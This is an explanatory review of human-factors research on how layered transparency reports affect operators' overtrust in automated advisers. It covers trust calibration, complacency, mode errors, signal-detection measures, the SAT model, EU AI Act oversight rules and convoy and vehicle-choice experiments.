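# Transparency of Learned Automation to Operators and Overtrust

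## Operators, automation and overtrust: the terms and measures

Automation has moved many people from doing a job to supervising a machine that does it. Pilots monitor autopilots, and control-room staff monitor largely automated plants. Supervisors are there partly to catch the machine's mistakes, but human-factors research (the study of how people work with equipment) has found for decades that they often miss them. They accept wrong output or stop checking. One proposed remedy is transparency, meaning that the system shows the person what it is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts.

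A task from the US Army Research Laboratory illustrates the supervisor's position. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) put participants in charge of a simulated convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned. Whenever the convoy neared a possible hazard on its planned route, a software adviser called RoboLeader proposed a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. RoboLeader was right 66% of the time. Messages from command showed whether a hazard was real or had cleared, so a participant who read them could catch the errors. But participants also had to search camera feeds for threats around the convoy and answer questions about the situation, so checking a route left less time for those duties.

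An *operator* is someone who supervises an automated system and can accept, reject or override what it does. *Scripted automation*, such as a car's cruise control, follows rules that its designers wrote, so someone could in principle list all its states. *Learned automation* gets its behaviour from a model that developers trained on data, and nobody wrote the rules it follows. Wright and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between automated systems that follow a script and autonomous ones that exercise some choice using information they gather. A system can exercise choice without learning, as when a route planner picks among thousands of roads using rules that a programmer wrote.

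### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the operator's act of following the automation or leaving a task to it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting decisions. For instance, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked students to rate six statements about an automated adviser on a five-point scale, and separately recorded how often they took its advice.

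The two measures can disagree because other factors help determine whether an attitude leads to action. Drawing on a framework from social psychology, Lee and See propose that beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes intention, and intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also affect reliance without changing trust.

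Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Suppose RoboLeader proposes two bad detours early in a mission, and the operator's trust drops. Then more threats appear on the camera feeds, and the operator no longer has time to read the messages from command and accepts every detour, so reliance rises although trust has fallen. Conversely, an operator may come to trust RoboLeader more but rely on it less, having learned the terrain well enough to overrule it.

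In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people whose questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See, who discuss the experiment, tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. A high score on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that someone will miss the automation's errors.

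Safety depends on how well an operator's trust fits the system, which Lee and See call *calibration*. *Overtrust* is trust greater than the automation's capabilities warrant, and *distrust* is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also define *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability barely changes trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust an automated adviser to handle traffic but not fog, and might trust it less now than a minute ago.

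Overtrust is hard to observe directly because trust and reliability are measured in different units, such as a score of 3.4 out of 5 for trust and 66% for reliability. Researchers therefore infer overtrust mainly from *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong output or failing to check when a check was due.

The standard terms for the ways people handle automation badly come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance on automation. It leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and it depends on the operator's workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable its state indicators are. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped, and it is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault is present in one check out of a thousand,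 an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy checks will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and operators will learn to ignore it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for what is left for the human to do, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

Any remedy for misuse may therefore produce disuse. A warning that makes operators reject everything would abolish overreliance and make the automation pointless.

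Two more terms describe how misuse comes about. *Complacency* is checking the automation less than its reliability warrants, typically while busy with other tasks. *Automation bias* is relying on the automation's advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong prompt. In the convoy task, an operator absorbed in the camera feeds who never opens the messages from command is complacent. An operator who has time to read the messages but relies on RoboLeader's proposal instead shows automation bias.

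Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. If this is right, telling operators to be careful will do little, which is one reason to look for a remedy in the design of the system instead.

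### Situation awareness and modes

An operator has to know what is going on to reject a bad recommendation. The usual term for this is *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels, each building on the one below. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, Level 2 is understanding what they mean together, and Level 3 is projecting what comes next. For example, a convoy operator at Level 1 sees a hazard icon on the map. At Level 2, the operator connects the icon with a later message and understands that the hazard has cleared. At Level 3, the operator foresees that the convoy can safely stay on its road.

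Automation tends to erode this awareness by taking the operator out of the control loop. Wright and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which intermediate automation helped operators perceive the situation better than more complete automation did, but did not help them understand it better. *Layered reporting* is meant to restore the missing awareness by giving the operator the automation's state (its current goals and actions), its reasons, and a forecast of outcomes with their uncertainty. The SAT model of Chen and colleagues (2014) matches these three layers to Endsley's three levels.

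Any situation includes the state of the automation. A *mode* is a state of the automation in which a given input or event produces a particular behaviour. A *mode error* occurs when the operator does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the "VCR" button and starts a film. When the phone rings, they press "mute", but nothing happens because "mute" works only after a press of the "TV" button. The remote doesn't show which mode it is in, so the viewer has to remember.

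*Mode awareness* is knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next in that mode. Knowing what it will do next becomes important once a device can change modes by itself, as Degani discovered on a highway one rainy night. Degani had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, Degani overrode the setting by pressing the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot the cruise control was on. On the exit ramp, Degani released the pedal, expecting the car to coast to a slow turn. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged into an empty intersection.

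Andre and Degani's analysis attributes this to the controls rather than to a forgetful driver. They mapped the system's states and found that the controls looked the same when the cruise control was on but had no speed set as when it was engaged but temporarily overridden. Releasing the pedal has opposite results in these two states, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls which result to expect.

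Events like this are called *automation surprises*, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that they are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's understanding of how it works has gaps, and the feedback about what it is doing and will do is weak. Pilots usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, sometimes with little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter collected questions from pilots, including what the system is doing now, why it did something, and what it will do next. These questions closely match the three layers of a layered report, so research on modes is relevant to transparency even where the researchers never used the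 word.

### Measuring resistance to wrong advice

An operator's decision to accept or reject an adviser's recommendation has four possible outcomes. Accepting right advice is a *hit* and rejecting it is a *miss*. Accepting wrong advice is a *false alarm* and rejecting it is a *correct rejection*. The name "false alarm" comes from signal detection research and doesn't refer to an actual alarm here. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, misses are disuse and false alarms are misuse.

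Two proportions summarise all four outcomes. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice accepted. The *correct rejection rate*, 1 − F, is the most direct measure of resistance to overtrust.

Signal detection theory combines H and F into two further numbers. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of its soundness, strong or weak. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets overlap, like two bell curves of equal width drawn side by side. The operator accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two curves:

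d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. *Response bias* is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a bias towards accepting. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers move rates of exactly 0 or 1 slightly towards 0.5 before calculating.

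A hypothetical example shows why all these numbers are needed. An adviser makes 100 recommendations; 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One operator sees only the recommendations. Two others, Operators A and B, also see the adviser's reasons.

| | No reasons | Reasons, Operator A | Reasons, Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| Correct rejections (of 20) | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 88 | 86 |
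| H | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 0.93 | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| c | −0.21 | −0.70 | −0.82 |

Operator A makes 16 more correct decisions than the operator without reasons and has twice the sensitivity, but accepts as many wrong recommendations. Operator B accepts more wrong recommendations than the operator without reasons, but still scores far better on total accuracy and d′. If p is the share of advice that is right, total accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). With p at 0.8, the hit rate (H) counts four times as much as the correct rejection rate (1 − F), so a gain in hits can hide a loss in resistance to wrong advice. A convoy operator who accepted all of RoboLeader's detours without looking would be right 66% of the time but would never catch an error.

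This happens with real operators too. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Among students who weren't told the adviser's confidence, a fuller display showing how it had scored each vehicle raised the hit rate from 0.85 to 0.91, but the correct rejection rate only from 0.72 to 0.73. Across all the students, average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5, and c moved from −0.25 to −0.39. The students used the advice more accurately overall, but still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong plans.

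A negative c can be appropriate, because an operator should lean towards accepting advice when most of it is right. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the cut-off that yields the most correct decisions is c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′. For Operator A this is −0.73, almost exactly the operator's actual cut-off. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does four times the harm of rejecting a right one, the best cut-off moves to zero, and the same operator is much too ready to agree. Whether a given amount of acceptance is overreliance therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and experiments that reward participants with course credit can't really settle that for a cockpit or a convoy.

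These terms allow three fairly precise questions about transparency. Does layered reporting reduce overtrust, that is, do operators reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice? What has research found about how operators lose track of a system's mode, and about what helps them keep track of it? How well do both sets of findings apply to a learned model, whose modes nobody can list in full and whose stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its output?

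## Theory: why layered reports might lower or raise overtrust

The SAT model, from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), sets out what a system could display to help its operator spot bad recommendations. It was written for people who supervise military robots and unmanned vehicles that make their own plans.

### The SAT model, level by level

The SAT levels describe what an interface shows and are based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows. The model also draws on a framework from artificial intelligence research that describes a software agent by its beliefs about the world, its desires (the goals it might pursue) and its intentions (the goals it has committed to). The model's third source is a proposal by John Lee, who co-wrote *Trust in automation*, that operators should be able to see a system's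 purpose, process and performance, and the history of each.

Level 1 describes the system's state: its current goal, progress, condition and proposed action. For example, FLEX-IT, a prototype control station for unmanned vehicles, draws a possible route on a map as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 gives the reasons for the plan, including the constraints, risks and trade-offs. For example, a planner might send a distant vehicle to a target when another is closer. Chen and colleagues describe a display in which the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can quickly see that the closer vehicle lacks the right equipment.

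Level 3 is the forecast: the expected outcome, the chance of success, the uncertainty around both, and the system's known limitations. It is the hardest level to display well because people read probabilities badly. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks large. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers. They also advise military designers to present the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, since people who are thinking about losses tend to take risks. That advice is in tension with the aim of reducing overtrust, because the same report cites research showing that people already give too little weight to bad outcomes, and a display that mentions only success won't correct that.

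Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels can stand alone. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasons. The boundaries between the levels are also loose. Chen and colleagues list past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared five early studies and found that they put different information in the same levels. The "high transparency" condition added the system's uncertainty in one study and the age of its information in another, so two experiments on "transparency" may have tested different things.

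In the original model, information passes only from system to operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) added communication from operator to system. In the paper's example, a planner reports that it has taken constraints x, y and z into account. The operator has an intelligence report that makes z irrelevant, and tells the planner to ignore z. If the planner had not stated its reasons, the operator might never have realised that an unimportant constraint was making the plan worse.

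The revision, called the Dynamic SAT model, also treats the three levels as parts of a loop. For example, a vehicle that chooses to drive to a tree will weigh the obstacles on the route and forecast its arrival. If it gets stuck in mud, its forecast is wrong and it has to choose a new goal, which changes its reasons and forecast. A report can therefore go out of date within one task. The operator can step in at any point to change the plan, question the reasons or correct the forecast.

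Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hoped that two-way communication would also solve information overload, because operators could tell the system what they need. But the operator who strikes out constraint z has read the report, has information the planner lacks, and has time to act on it. Two-way communication helps operators less if they have stopped paying attention, though they are the ones who most need help.

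### Lyons's model and the older demand for observability

Lyons (2013) proposed a broader model for robots in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, a year before the SAT model appeared. One half of it, *robot-to-human* transparency, covers what the robot should convey about itself: its purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses data, and what it understands about its surroundings. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot is supposed to be flying back to base.

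*Robot-of-human* transparency covers what the robot should convey about its understanding of the person, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems tired or overloaded. The 2014 SAT model had no equivalent, though the 2018 revision added the division of labour. Lyons suggests that a robot might recommend taking on more of the work when it detects that the operator is overloaded. This would relieve the operator but also give the machine more control when the operator is least able to check it.

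Lyons also wants operators to understand in advance what a robot was built for and when it might override them. Much of this belongs in training, since a display can't convey a system's whole design philosophy during a mission.

Both models refine what Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked of designers in *How to make automated systems team players*. They argued that many combinations of people and machines work only because the people make up for uncommunicative machines, and that designers should build in two properties from the start. *Observability* means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. *Directability* means that users can redirect it smoothly when they see a need. This definition of observability covers the state and forecast layers but not reasons. Directability is an early version of the return channel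 that the SAT model gained sixteen years later.

Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes them as "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the first sense if its operator forgets it is there and feels present at the remote site. A system is transparent in the second sense if the operator can see its workings. Layered reporting concerns the second sense. Making automation invisible could well make overtrust worse, since an operator who has forgotten about a machine has little reason to check it.

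### The case for less overtrust

Without a report, an operator has to learn how reliable a system is from its record, which takes time. Lee and See describe experiments in which a fault lowered trust partly at once and partly later, and trust recovered gradually after the fault had gone. Trust based on a record also tends to reflect an average. For example, an adviser might be right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, with fog on a quarter of days, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. An operator who always trusts it at that level trusts it too little in clear weather and far too much in fog.

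A report could show the operator when the adviser is less reliable than its average. If the display shows that the adviser depends on a camera and that fog has cut the camera's range, the operator can predict that today's advice is likely to be poor. Trust then follows reliability case by case, which Lee and See call high specificity, and the operator checks or rejects more of the foggy-day advice while still accepting the rest. Lyons makes the same argument about a rescue robot whose sensors work badly in mountains. An operator who knows this can send a different robot or a human search party.

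Some of the research that Lee and See review supports the idea that what matters is whether people can predict the automation's behavior. People will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large, constant one. In another experiment, the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight.

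On this account, a good report will often lower trust. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. A questionnaire showing that operators trust a more transparent system more is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the theory. The theory predicts that operators will reject wrong advice more often and accept right advice at least as often.

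The argument that layered reports lower overtrust assumes that a report differs depending on whether the advice is right or wrong. In Wright and colleagues' convoy task, a message that recommends a detour because of dense fog is the same whether the fog is still there or lifted an hour ago. The message accurately explains the recommendation but doesn't help the operator tell whether the detour is needed.

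### How a report could increase overtrust

A plausible rationale may make operators more likely to accept a recommended plan, because they judge whether the rationale makes sense instead of looking for a better plan. A recommendation without a rationale can also have this effect. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 flight-planning experiment in which 36% of the participants who saw a poor suggestion before exploring the options themselves chose it. Adding reasons could expose the flaw, as in the example of constraint z, or make the poor plan more convincing. Reasons are more likely to make it convincing when they are true but leave out the fact that would reveal the flaw.

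Reports may also raise trust simply because they look professional. Lee and See collected many cases in which the form of a display changed trust without giving any information about accuracy. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it came with a formal photograph of its author. People relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Concrete, well-organised information generally raises trust, and a well-designed layered report has both qualities.

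According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, showing when a system is uncertain can even increase trust in a less reliable system, because operators come to trust it to signal when it may be wrong. This trust is reasonable if the system flags most of its errors. If it flags only a few, operators will take the absence of a warning as reassurance and may accept errors they would otherwise have caught.

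Overload is a more familiar worry. Chen and colleagues accept that more information means more reading, though they expect some relief when the system does calculations that the operator would otherwise have to do. Lyons warns that a display with too much information may confuse and frustrate its users. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, turned the worry into a mathematical model. It treats a person's sense of control over decisions as a quantity that fluctuates at random around a trend. The trend depends on the amount of explanation, I:

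μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

μ₀ is the rate at which the sense of control grows without explanations, β is the fixed amount by which processing each unit of explanation lowers that rate, and γ adds a reduction that gets larger with each further unit. With illustrative values of 0.06 for μ₀ and 0.01 for both β and γ, the trend is +0.04 with one unit of explanation, zero with two and −0.06 with three. People disengage when their sense of control falls to a lower limit, and this limit is lower for those with more working memory. The model's best policy is to explain while the person's sense of control is high and the accumulated load is low, and to hold back otherwise.

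Margondai and Mouloua tested the model with computer simulations, which show what follows from the equations but not whether people behave that way. In their model, the person eventually gives up on the AI's help, which is disuse. An overloaded operator might instead stop reading and accept everything. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report something closer to this from the RoboLeader research, where too much information produced nearly as much complacency as a bare recommendation. Overload can therefore lead to underuse or overuse, and the theory doesn't predict which.

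Finally, operators may not read the report. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an *automation conundrum*, in which operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when they need to as automation becomes more capable and reliable. Lee and See describe a loop that would produce this result. Operators monitor a trusted system less often, so they miss some of its faults, and their trust keeps growing. A report is one more thing to monitor. If the system is nearly always right, the report will nearly always show no problem, and operators will learn that they can skip it. Van de Merwe and colleagues raise the possibility of a "free lunch", in which transparency eases the conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation, but a report can do this only if operators keep reading it.

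### A simple model of when to check

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these arguments fit together. It resembles an idea that Lee and See take from the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, that an operator who monitors well balances the effort of looking against the probability of a failure.

Let p be the operator's *perceived* probability that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and k the cost of checking. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when:

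pL > k

Suppose a bad detour delays a convoy by 1,000 seconds and checking a route takes 60 seconds. A layered report puts the relevant facts beside the route, which cuts the checking time to 30 seconds. The report also makes the adviser look more competent, so operators think an error is less likely. The table shows the effect on two operators, one wary and one trusting.

| | Perceived probability of error (p) | Expected loss without a check (pL) | Cost of checking (k) | Does the operator check? |
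|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary operator, no report | 8% | 80 s | 60 s | Yes |
| Wary operator, with report | 2% | 20 s | 30 s | No |
| Trusting operator, no report | 5% | 50 s | 60 s | No |
| Trusting operator, with report | 4% | 40 s | 30 s | Yes |

The report halves the effort of checking for both operators. The wary operator finds it so persuasive that checking no longer seems worthwhile. The trusting operator's opinion barely changes, but checking is now easier, so this operator starts to check. In general, a report makes checking more attractive if it reduces the effort of checking (k) by a larger proportion than the operator's estimate of the chance of an error (p), and less attractive if it reduces p by a larger proportion.

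So far the report has affected every recommendation equally, but a good report would make wrong recommendations look worse than right ones. Suppose that 8 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a better report makes 20 of the 100 look doubtful, including 7 of the 8 wrong ones. Each doubtful recommendation then has a 35% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from accepting it is 350 seconds and a 30-second check is worthwhile. Each of the other 80 has a 1 in 80 chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 12.5 seconds, so a check isn't worth the time. If both operators judge these chances correctly, each will check the same 20 recommendations and catch seven errors.

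The report raises the correct rejection rate from zero to 87.5% for the trusting operator, who used to check nothing, and lowers it from 100% to 87.5% for the wary operator, who used to check everything. The wary operator is still better off, because checking all 100 routes took 6,000 seconds, while checking 20 takes 600 and the one missed error adds 1,000. Even if the report takes 10 seconds to read for each route, the total is only 2,600 seconds. The same report can therefore raise or lower resistance to wrong advice depending on how much the operator checked before, and a lower correct rejection rate isn't always a sign of overtrust.

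That conclusion depends on the stakes. If a bad detour led into an ambush and the loss were ten times as great, the expected loss would be 125 seconds for each of the 80 reassuring recommendations, and the operator should check all of them.

Reading time also explains why a good report might go unread. An operator who would otherwise accept a recommendation unchecked can't gain more from reading the report than the expected loss, pL. If the operator believes that only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, pL is 5 seconds, less than the 10 seconds it takes to read the report. The operator then has no reason to open the report, however informative it is, but might if it were quicker to read.

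Real operators don't do these sums, and they are poor judges of small probabilities. They may also bear little of the loss, in which case they will check less than their employer or the public would want. The model's most generous assumption is that a check always reveals an error if there is one. Such a check needs evidence from outside the system, like the messages from command in the convoy task. An operator who checks a recommendation only by rereading the report will miss any error that is also in the report.

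### The same premise in European rules

Lawmakers have adopted the hopeful version of the theory, that transparency can lower overtrust. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

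The article's wording requires awareness of the bias. If instructions don't prevent the bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, a warning in the manual might help satisfy the article without changing what operators do. The article also doesn't set a test, such as a minimum correct rejection rate, that would show whether oversight works.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

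The Act does not directly cover most aviation products, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed its own approach. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, treats explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. The information should be suitably detailed and timed, which addresses the concern about overload. Its reliability is harder to establish for a learned model, because nobody wrote down the rules that the explanation is supposed to describe.

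## Laboratory experiments with scripted advisers

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so it is easy to count how many of the wrong ones people accept. Much of this work on layered reporting comes from researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, who built the RoboLeader convoy task and others like it, and from researchers at the University of Western Australia, who have run a series of experiments in which students choose between unmanned vehicles with an adviser's help.

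### The RoboLeader convoy

In Wright and colleagues' convoy task, each participant guided the vehicles through three missions of about half an hour each. RoboLeader proposed six detours per mission, four right and two wrong. A message from RoboLeader or from command arrived about every 30 seconds, and some of command's messages were about other units and irrelevant to the convoy. Before starting, participants trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a test.

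Sixty people completed Experiment 1, in three groups of 20. The first group saw only a recommendation to change the route. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six hours.

Another 60 people completed Experiment 2, which used the same three kinds of message but gave participants more information about the terrain. The map in Experiment 1 marked hazards only on the planned route, while the map in Experiment 2 also marked them on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, since they covered every marked hazard and the weight RoboLeader had given it.

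| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong detours accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: right detours rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 1: reported trust (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Experiment 1: d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Experiment 1: c | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Experiment 2: wrong detours accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
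| Experiment 2: right detours rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Experiment 2: reported trust (12 to 84) | 50.95 | 51.75 | 52.00 |
| Experiment 2: d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Experiment 2: c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The values of d′ and c follow from each group's average acceptance rates, so they are rougher than values worked out person by person.

In Experiment 1, participants who saw only the recommendation rejected 46% of the wrong detours, while those who also saw the reason rejected 81%. Showing reasons led to almost no additional rejections of right detours. Participants differed widely. Eight accepted all six wrong detours, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Seventeen accepted none of the wrong detours, and only two of those had seen no reasons.

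Only command's messages showed whether a hazard had cleared, and all three groups received them, so it isn't obvious why the reasons helped. The reasons probably told people which hazard to look for in the messages, which made checking easier. The average decision took about 7.5 seconds with or without a reason.

The experimenters told participants in Experiment 1 that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the planned route. Participants who weren't sure whether a hazard had cleared therefore had a good reason to take the detour, so some of the acceptances that Wright and colleagues count as complacency may have been caution.

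The group that performed best in Experiment 1 reported the lowest trust in RoboLeader, though the difference was significant only against the third group. It also rated RoboLeader significantly less usable than both other groups did. This pattern would be expected if reasons make people more critical of an adviser that is wrong a third of the time. A designer who chose among the three displays based on users' reported trust would have picked the third, with which people accepted more than twice as many wrong detours as with the second.

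Adding the age of each report in the third display undid most of the benefit of the reasons. This is puzzling, because age should be useful: a six-hour-old warning of fog is more likely to be out of date than a one-hour-old warning. Wright and colleagues suggest that people didn't know how to interpret the extra figure and deferred to RoboLeader. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined participants' eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* and concluded that people without reasons were probably complacent, whereas people who saw the age as well as the reasons were more likely overwhelmed.

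The questionnaires don't fit that account well, and a single added number is not much information to overload anyone. The third group reported less time pressure and frustration than the second, and no more workload overall. It also did better on questions about what was around the convoy. Perhaps this group watched the camera feeds at the expense of the routes, a possibility the technical report also raises.

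The third display gave only a time, with no predicted outcome and no confidence or uncertainty. The convoy experiments are therefore evidence about reasons and do not test the forecast layer.

The three groups in Experiment 2 did not differ significantly. Giving reasons could have helped only a little, because people who saw only the recommendation already rejected five of the six wrong detours. With 20 people per group, the experiment could also detect only fairly large effects.

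People who saw no reasons made fewer wrong acceptances in the experiment that marked the hazards on both routes (1.00, compared with 3.25 in the other experiment). This difference was about as large as the fall that reasons produced in Experiment 1. But they also rejected more good detours (3.75, compared with 0.85). They were hardly better at telling good detours from bad ones (d′ was 1.5, compared with 1.4), while their bias moved from strongly in favour of accepting to slightly against. Their average score fell from 14.1 correct decisions out of 18 to 13.2.

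The extra hazard markings mostly replaced misuse with disuse, though they would seem to have fixed overtrust if judged by correct rejections alone. This comparison is less secure than one between randomly assigned groups, because the two experiments ran separately and the decisions in the second were harder, taking nearly 11 seconds on average.

Experiment 2 also suggests that reports help some people more than others. Participants who scored as prone to complacency on a questionnaire rejected fewer wrong detours, the opposite of what Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 with monitoring failures. Of the three groups, only the two that saw reasons showed this gap. People with less working memory accepted more wrong detours. A long explanation may benefit people who are willing and able to work through it. However, Experiment 1 found no link with complacency scores, and each comparison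 had only about ten people per side, so the result could easily be chance.

### Choosing between two vehicles

The students in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues had a simpler job than the convoy operators, with no camera feeds to watch. For each mission, they compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily someone could detect them. Percentages showed how much each factor mattered. Symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain, and a symbol on a vehicle's path raised or lowered one of its scores by a stated amount. The adviser combined this information and named one vehicle as Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, then found out which was right.

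Each participant completed 100 missions with a sparser display and 100 with a fuller one. The sparser display showed only how the adviser had ranked the importance of the three scores. The fuller display labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score and drew the scores as bars. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the adviser had taken into account, with the amount it had added or subtracted. In the SAT model's terms, the fuller display added reasons and projected effects.

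When the adviser was wrong, it had either overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. With the fuller display, a student could catch either kind of error by comparing the map with the bar. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the bar. If it had miscalculated the effect, the two showed different amounts. A tenth of the correct recommendations also contained an error, too small to change the answer, so that students wouldn't reject every plan with a visible error.

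The adviser's report always accurately described how it had reached its answer, including where it had gone wrong, and the correct facts were always visible. The group used the same kind of display in its other experiments with this task. The experiments therefore test reports only under nearly ideal conditions, which a learned model may not meet.

Even so, the fuller display barely changed how often students caught a wrong plan. The table shows the results for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels, scaled to 100 missions. Plan A was right in 75 of those missions and wrong in 25.

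| Per 100 missions | Sparser display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (of 75) | 63.75 | 68.25 |
| Wrong plans rejected (of 25) | 18.00 | 18.25 |
| Wrong plans accepted (of 25) | 7.00 | 6.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81.75 | 86.50 |
| d′ | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.36 |

Of the 4.75 additional correct decisions, 4.5 were right plans that students would otherwise have turned down. Only a quarter of one was a wrong plan they would otherwise have accepted. (The paper's table of overall averages swaps the hit rates of the two displays, but its breakdown by group and its statistical tests agree that the fuller display raised the hit rate.)

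The last two rows follow from the formulas for sensitivity and bias. For the fuller display, H is 0.91 and F is 0.27, so that:

d′ = z(0.91) − z(0.27) = 1.34 − (−0.61) = 1.95

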